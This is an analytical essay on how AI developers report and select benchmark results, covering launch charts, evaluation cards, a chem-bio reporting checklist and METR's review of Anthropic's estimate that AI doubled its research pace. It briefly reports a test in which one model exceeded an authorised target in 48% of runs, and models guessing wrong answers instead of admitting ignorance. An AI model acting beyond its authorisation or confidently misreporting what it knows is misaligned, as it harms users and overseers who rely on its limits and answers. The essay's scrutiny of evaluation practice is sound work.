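Wang and colleagues recalculated the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks that their fuller audit had flagged. The leading agent's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed tasks with major faults, and to 90.8% when they also removed those with minor faults. The higher scores don't prove that the tasks were faulty, since removing hard but fair tasks would raise scores too. The top three agents kept their places, but the order below them depended on how strict the audit was. The agent Warp fell four places when the researchers removed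 only the tasks with major faults, and rose seven when they also removed those with minor faults.

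## What developers' release reports show and leave out

Outsiders can audit a test whose questions are public, but an audit can't reveal results that the developer never published. For most new models, outsiders rely on two documents that the developer writes. The launch announcement is a short page for customers, and news reports draw heavily on it. The system card is longer and also covers safety.

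### A year of launch announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies. The researchers read press releases and company blog posts but excluded system cards and technical papers, because they wanted to know how developers present their models to the general public. They recorded by hand every benchmark the announcements mentioned, 231 in total.

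Developers describe the same test in different words, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks by what each test's makers say it measures, using 22 categories under eight headings. One researcher assigned the categories and the other two reviewed the assignments. Nobody knows how often independent coders would have agreed, which weakens claims about categories but doesn't affect the count of who used which benchmark.

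That count shows little overlap. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the fifteenth about 3% of the time.

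These percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem. A benchmark that one developer used once counts as much as AIME 2025, and 74.5% of the announcements mentioned at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. The collection also includes models that generate images, audio or video, whose developers have no reason to report a mathematics score.

Baack and colleagues call the benchmarks "flexible narrative devices" that developers use to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. Part of their evidence is that developers label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a programming test, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Some developers called it a reasoning test, xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text".

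Developers also increasingly choose tests they made themselves. They fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and more than half of those dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Criticism of a test seemed to have little effect on whether developers cited it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that test in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse's report.

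This is good evidence that developers present results to suit their message, but weaker evidence that they hide bad results, because Baack and colleagues could see only the scores developers published. Some of the behaviour also has more ordinary explanations. Hard programming problems do require reasoning, and a developer may keep reporting a flawed test so that customers can compare the new model with older ones.

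None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or with resistance to malicious instructions, which developers usually cover in the system card. By September 2026 this division was less strict. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported results from a test it had built itself, which measured how often its models went beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

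### Scores without their settings

A published score is hard to check without knowing how the developer ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that information is missing, using about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from a shared repository, leaderboards and direct contributions, and they over-represent English-language tests and the largest models.

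For rerunning an ordinary test, their minimum is only the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. For tests of agents, they also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even with all of this recorded, a rerun might not reproduce the score, because the list omits the hardware and the random seed.

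Reuel and colleagues counted 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required items. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

The database held results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the developers' records.

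Independent confirmation is also rare. Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in the database, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was usually a leaderboard or another outside evaluator. Results from the developer alone were most common in tests of agents, where they made up only 15.1%. Many of the 5,816 models are presumably too obscure for more than one party to test.

When two organisations report results on the same metric, their scores often differ. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that could be compared this way, the gap exceeded the study's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance, which matters on small tests. Still, readers usually can't tell whether different test settings explain a gap.

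### Missing fields and intent

The gap between the developers' 0.0% and the third parties' 16.6% is poor evidence that developers mean to hide anything. Third parties, who mostly have no model to sell, left out five sixths of the same settings, so much of the omission must be habit. A company that omitted settings to protect weak results would also presumably report them for some of its strong ones, which would put the developers' figure above zero.

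Some of the information may be missing only from the database. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be empty by choice or because nobody captured the information. They found that every agent result lacked the limits on the run, although some evaluators, including METR, publish such limits.

The same problem also affects their finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have, or three of the 28 fields on their list. Many of the 28 fields come from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore almost certainly had no description, and its score may reflect the state of the database more than what its makers wrote.

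Missing settings make a score harder to interpret, whatever the reason they are missing. If the settings had been published, readers might have learned in minutes why Anthropic and Epoch AI got such different GPQA scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Missing settings alone are not evidence that a developer meant to obscure its results, but documenting only the tests its model wins would be.

### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

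A developer benefits when its model scores low on tests for dangerous capabilities, so readers need to know how hard the developer tried to get a high score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests. The standard's first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

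| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has and who wrote the marking criteria |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards active |
| Model performance | 3 | The range of uncertainty and the number of runs |
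| Baseline | 5 | How skilled people did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the merged draft. Five people scored two recent system cards with a nearly finished version to see whether different readers would reach similar verdicts, and the team clarified the wording afterwards.

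A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. To meet the minimum for the criterion on thresholds, the developer must say whether a given score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. To earn the full point, the developer must give the actual score ranges, explain the reason for them, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates achieve, rules out expert-level help with laboratory problems. A higher score only means that more testing is needed. A developer that sets no threshold in advance can look at the score and then decide that it is reassuring.

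Developers may object that publishing such details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let them leave out sensitive material if they show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. But the description would give readers enough information to see that the test was useless.

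### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the system cards of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately and settled disagreements in meetings with the third. The team then sent its judgments to the three companies for comment.

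Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one card, but no single card came close to meeting that many for any single test. For its best-documented test, the o3 card met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 card on 11 of 23, and the Gemini card on 5 of 19.

The gaps were in different places. Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test and omitted the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. The missing expert scores made a large difference. Google's card showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' results, the model was ahead of them on three of the six and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the people had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

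OpenAI's card for o3 is a clearer case of progress that readers could not see. On the same virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated at 59%.

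OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so this was hardly deceptive. But a reader of the card would have concluded, probably wrongly, that a capability relevant to biological weapons had not changed.

No card met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest possible reasons other than concealment. An example question might reveal something dangerous or leak into training data, and the methods for getting the best performance may be commercially valuable. But they argue that developers can redact sensitive parts of a question, as OpenAI did in an earlier study, and that a single published question leaks very little.

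All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the cards by their own standard, and the companies had written the cards before it existed. The scores describe spring 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current system cards, especially since the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities from "additional informational assessments". STREAM calls for this kind of distinction because it lets readers see which tests the safety decision depended on.

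### The launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model, with charts that included ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised "a new standard for professional work" at lower cost, and it changed its choice of tests to match.

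According to the blogger thezvi, the new charts covered nine tests, mostly of professional, scientific and programming work. Most of the charts plotted scores against cost. On those, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's models had similar best scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score much more cheaply. Some charts showed only OpenAI models. Thezvi called the charts "somewhat selected".

The comparisons published in the press had a similar slant. The table combines those in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

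| Test | OpenAI's claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, professional work | Astra 5.5 points higher at about 5% of the cost | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, legal work | Astra passes more than twice as often at about a sixth of the cost | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, research | Astra 9 points higher at under a third of the cost | GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierCode 2.0, programming | Sol within 0.5 points at about a fifth of the cost | GPT-6.2 Astra |
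| GDPval v2, professional work | Astra 6.2 points higher with 22% fewer output tokens | GPT-6 Astra |
| LifeVal, everyday tasks | Sol scores higher at about a seventh of the cost | GPT-6 Astra |

In four of the six tests, the competitor is another OpenAI model. The last two tests are OpenAI's own, and GDPval v2 is internal, so outsiders cannot verify the 6.2 points.

For the first and most striking claim, OpenAI made an unusual comparison between Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable 5.2 at the maximum setting. The maximum setting gave Fable its best chance of a high score but also made it look as expensive as possible. According to thezvi, Fable led Astra on an outside index only at the maximum setting, and the two tied when Fable ran at xhigh. A customer who wanted Astra's level of quality from Fable would probably choose a lower setting and pay less than the chart implies.

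Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model had replaced Fable. OpenAI disclosed this difference, and it can't explain Astra's lead. The lead would disappear on the 113 shared tasks only if Astra had scored about 75 points higher on the nine excluded tasks than on the shared ones.

The size of the cost saving depends on the test. OpenAI reported that the new Astra cost less than a third as much as its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that a task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $4.00 with the new model and $6.24 with the old one, which makes the new model's cost 64% of the old one's. Both figures can be right because the tests use different tasks.

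Outside testing nevertheless confirmed the main message. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. The new Astra gained 5 points on the index and came second to Fable 5.2. OpenAI included the index in its charts even though Astra did not lead it, which counts against the idea that it showed only results where its model came first.

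Artificial Analysis also found that Astra made no progress on the firm's index of coding agents, and that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than the model it replaced, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. When the models did not know the answer to a factual question, Astra guessed wrongly instead of admitting it 59% of the time, and Sol did so 55% of the time. Neither measure appears in thezvi's list of OpenAI's charts. A reader who saw only the programming claim in the table, which compares two models released on the same day, would not have learned that coding performance had stalled on a prominent outside test. OpenAI had the overall index in time for its launch, so it may have had the coding result too, but that is a guess.

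Some of Astra's weaknesses would not have appeared on any chart. The 30-person company Every, which had early access, found that Astra stopped too soon when building software from start to finish and wrote worse than its predecessor. Users with hard mathematical problems were much happier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on release that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

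### Good reasons to choose, and what choosing does to a chart

Developers have to choose which results to report, because a launch page with every result would be unreadable. Old tests also stop being informative. In September, OpenAI declared ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath's top tier saturated, so readers lost little when it left them out in November. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous of the two harnesses. A company that sells to law firms and banks also has good reason to report legal and financial tests. Large evaluations are expensive, and some rival models may not be available in time to be tested.

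Even a reasonable choice of tests distorts the picture if the developer makes it after seeing the results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival overall, but the gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs 20 tests and publishes the five most favourable, its model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average, compared with about zero if it had named the five tests beforehand. Every published score will be accurate, and an outsider who reruns the five tests may well get the same scores, because some of the variation comes from real differences in what the two models are good at.

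The same arithmetic applies in reverse to tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer could publish the five lowest scores. It also applies to private testing before a leaderboard entry, where the developer picks among versions of a model instead of among tests.

Saturation can't explain every change between OpenAI's two launches. OpenAI included a chart for the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, but the test is not on thezvi's list for November, and OpenAI's September summary did not name it among the saturated tests. There may be a good reason for this. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February, it published its audit and explained the decision, so readers could judge the reason. A sentence on the launch page would let readers do the same for any other test that a developer drops.

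## Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both passages. Outsiders learned of the private passage in November, after Anthropic let METR read the full report and study its internal data for eleven weeks.

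Launch charts and public benchmarks don't show how fast a company's research is moving. But Anthropic has tied some of its safeguards to that speed, so its own estimate affects which precautions it has promised to take.

### Two years of progress in one

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026, which sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the faster pace comes from AI automating research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

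The threshold exists because of the danger of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that each model would then arrive faster than the last, leaving people less time to check that it is safe before it helps build another. By the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The cost of these measures gives the company a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold yet.

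Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, dealt with whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research outright. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and objected that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR also found that the report's staff survey was too small to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

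Outside tests could not supply the missing information as easily in August. METR had been warning since May that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's newest models at all.

### The August report, public and private

Anthropic published its risk report for February to July on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests were saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software.

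The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below 2x for the speed-up. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but did not rule out that the speed-up had passed 2x. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

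METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

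Much of this disagreement is about what an early warning should require. Anthropic publicly reported its best estimate, which was under 2, while METR asked whether a value over 2 was plausible. If a company waits until its best estimate reaches the threshold, there is about an even chance that it has already crossed it, which defeats the purpose of a warning. METR's standard could lead Anthropic to take expensive precautions too early, because a measurement this uncertain could make 2 look plausible when the true figure was 1.5. But acting too early is better than acting too late when the threshold is meant to give time to prepare.

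By METR's account, the public report gave outsiders a less accurate view than Anthropic's own evidence supported. That obscured progress, though there is little sign that Anthropic meant to mislead. The public wording fairly summarized the central estimate but left out the doubt about it. Anthropic also showed METR the private version, and did not use its redaction right to stop METR from reporting that the public one understated the acceleration. When the report came out, the blogger thezvi credited the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

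### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's larger study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on it and held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for internal models, the computing power used in training, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed about measuring the acceleration.

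Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive and kept certain topics out of the interviews. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the models' scores are Anthropic's own measurements.

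As with Sol, METR took no payment but used the developer's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This counts in favour of its judgment, because it had not set out to confirm the finding.

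Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### From 1.1 to 2.9

The main public evidence for this conclusion is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, METR estimated that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The table uses METR's estimates to show how many months the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

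| METR's estimate | Times the earlier pace | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 23 (18–34) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Overall judgment, with the redacted evidence | about 2 (1.3–3) | about 24 (16–36) |

The whole interval in the first row lies well above 1, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. An index has no natural unit, so the result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

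At 1.1, Anthropic would have made 13 months of progress in 12, which hardly anyone would call an acceleration. So the index alone can't rule out that very little changed, and METR's confidence must come partly from evidence the public has not seen.

The 1.4 in the third row is harder to explain than the other figures. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If so, some of the later rise was only a correction, and the true acceleration was probably closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, other developers' earlier scores overstate their progress, and Anthropic's record is the better guide.

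If the pace since October 2025 is the same in both calculations, the earlier pace must be about 36% higher with all developers included for the ratio to drop from 1.9 to 1.4. The disagreement between these readings is therefore largely about the pace in 2024 and 2025, not about what Anthropic's newest models can do.

The baseline also matters for the policy. METR noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and dividing the later pace by that rate could give a ratio below 1.9. This is a serious argument for Anthropic's caution. But AI may already have helped somewhat in 2025, which would make the baseline too fast and the ratio too low.

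### Models the public has not used

The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. According to 80,000 Hours, all three are better than any model the public has seen.

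Without them, a reader could instead interpret the index as showing a sudden step up at Claude Mythos, in spring 2026, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, as thezvi describes. Epoch AI's index of public models from all developers rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024, which fits that interpretation better than a doubling.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Anthropic's index had been rising by 10 points a year and jumped by an extra 9 points in April 2026. It would gain 19 points between October 2025 and October 2026, the same as if its pace had lastingly risen to 1.9 times the old rate. Only the models after April can show which explanation is right. In the six months after April, the index would gain 5 points if the jump was a one-off and 9.5 if the faster pace was lasting.

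The data for that later period come from Models 2, 3 and 4, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump and also raised the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, had given at least 1.5.

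These figures do not prove that Anthropic's research was speeding up from month to month, since part of the increase came from adding data. Three models trained within about four months are also a small sample. They come from one company and probably share methods, so if the index scores one incorrectly, it may score all three incorrectly.

METR dated each internal model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts internal models on the same timeline as public ones. If Anthropic always released its models three months after its staff began to use them, an outsider's chart would lag by three months but have the same slope. The slope becomes misleading when the delay grows or the company stops releasing its best models. Three unreleased models in a row may mean that one of these changes has happened, or may only mean that a launch was close.

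Anthropic's internal models therefore create a larger gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know than a setting missing from a system card does. Even with perfect tests of every public model, an outsider would have found only weak evidence for a lasting acceleration.

### How METR reached 80%

The policy's definition requires both a faster pace and that AI be a plausible cause of it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain.

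METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, because Anthropic's computing power was growing but the growth had not sped up in a way that could explain the result. A wave of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part then. But 80,000 Hours reports that METR thought such causes could not explain why the faster pace had lasted so long.

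Interviews supported this, though not unanimously. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two, so the team skipped some experiments, but that with AI they now ran many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic employees used emoji to vote in informal Slack polls on how much AI sped up their own work. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and an employee who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

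Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, argues that a twelvefold gain for individuals is about what a doubling of overall progress would require. In her simple model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute grows at a rate c and efficiency at a rate m, their combined growth is c + m. Doubling this while compute keeps its old rate requires efficiency to grow at

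2(c + m) − c = c + 2m

which is 2 + c/m times its old rate. If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency must grow three times as fast. If efficiency contributed twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra works with a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Making software more efficient takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in efficiency, so making software 2 to 3 times as efficient takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra adds that each further improvement is harder to find, and estimates the required gain in labour at roughly 10 times.

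That is close to 12, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, the range before the final adjustment would be about 3 to 5, and if it counted for one third, the range would be 8 to 27. The calculation is most useful for showing that employees can feel ten times faster even though the company's models improve only twice as fast.

Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was not yet making research twice as fast may have been literally correct if AI supplied only 80% of the extra progress. METR's October estimate was that research was moving at 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The same calculation for the 1.97 in the private August report gives about 1.8, or less if AI's share was smaller in July, as METR's account of a growing share suggests.

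But the threshold in Cotra's summary is a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI, which does not clearly require AI to produce the whole doubling. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic was more guarded, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Because the central estimate is close to 2 and the baseline is in doubt, METR's word "plausible" is easier to defend than either claim.

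### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic has also tried to directly measure AI's part in its research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

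Using Claude as the judge is an obvious weakness, since its developer has a stake in the answer and outsiders can't repeat the exercise on private work. However, a steady bias in the judge could not account for the rise. In February the judge rated Claude as leading under 1% of the work, so it could have wrongly credited Claude with at most 1%. The same bias in August would explain only about one of the 26 points.

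A bias that changed between the two months is harder to rule out. If Anthropic used a newer model for the August ratings, that model might apply the label more readily. Even the same model might misread newer work, because an agent that writes a confident plan can appear to lead when a person chose the direction. Anthropic could test for both problems by having one model rate both months again and having people rate a random sample from each month without knowing its date.

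The index would not measure the speed-up even if every rating were right. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work would take people, and Claude does its part instantly. The remaining 74% still takes as long, so the work as a whole goes only 1.35 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, as in Cotra's estimate, people would also have to do the other 74% about seven times as fast with AI's help. Staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

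Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The index is a weak basis for these dates because the parts of research that Claude took over first were probably the easiest to hand over, and the rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show how hard the rest will be.

### What Anthropic removed

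METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact it. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

The missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. One of METR's more worrying findings was that it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Readers get almost no supporting detail for this finding, and METR said it was not confident in it because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

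METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It had set out its right to disclose redactions in an October statement on transparency, and under that right it could also say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

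This right made the report much easier to judge. Without it, readers would have taken the AECI chart for the main basis of METR's conclusion, when most of the best evidence was elsewhere. But readers still can't tell how strong the hidden evidence is. thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

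METR said it regretted the redactions because the evidence was ambiguous. An evaluator can omit the data with little harm when a single measurement settles a question. But METR reached its conclusion by weighing evidence that pointed in different directions, and other experts might have weighed it differently. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

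The breadth of Anthropic's right to redact was a poor predictor of how much it would redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is another METR review, published two weeks earlier. Anthropic could veto its publication or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and did a fairly light review, so there was much less to protect. METR's deeper access in the later study gave it better evidence but also meant that Anthropic had more to redact.

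### No roadmap for rivals

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic did so because the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR.

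The argument that disclosure would give rivals a roadmap is strong for some of the evidence. Suppose METR had learned which stage of training gained most from AI help, or which research tasks Anthropic now gives to agents. A rival that saw those details could copy Anthropic's approach within weeks, and a public that fears a race between developers should not want that to happen.

The safety argument for withholding figures is weaker for growth rates and forecasts. A rival that knew algorithmic efficiency had improved by some factor in a year would not learn how to achieve the same, though it might learn where to invest. It would learn even less from a forecast of a future model's scores. Anthropic has commercial reasons to withhold such figures, particularly with a share sale planned for later in November, but withholding them protects the company and does little for anyone else's safety.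 Anthropic had already allowed METR to publish the most useful hint, that heavy use of AI had probably doubled the pace of progress at a leading developer.

Neither reason justifies showing the evidence to only one outside group. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full 100 pages under the same secrecy, without rivals learning anything, and then say whether it would have reached the same figures of 2 and 80%. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

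A second opinion would be especially valuable because the field has no agreed method for this kind of assessment. In September Cotra had warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature, since the companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can vouch for accounts without publishing every invoice because accounting rules are settled and public. METR had to work out its method as it went along, and outsiders can't fully examine that method without seeing what METR applied it to.

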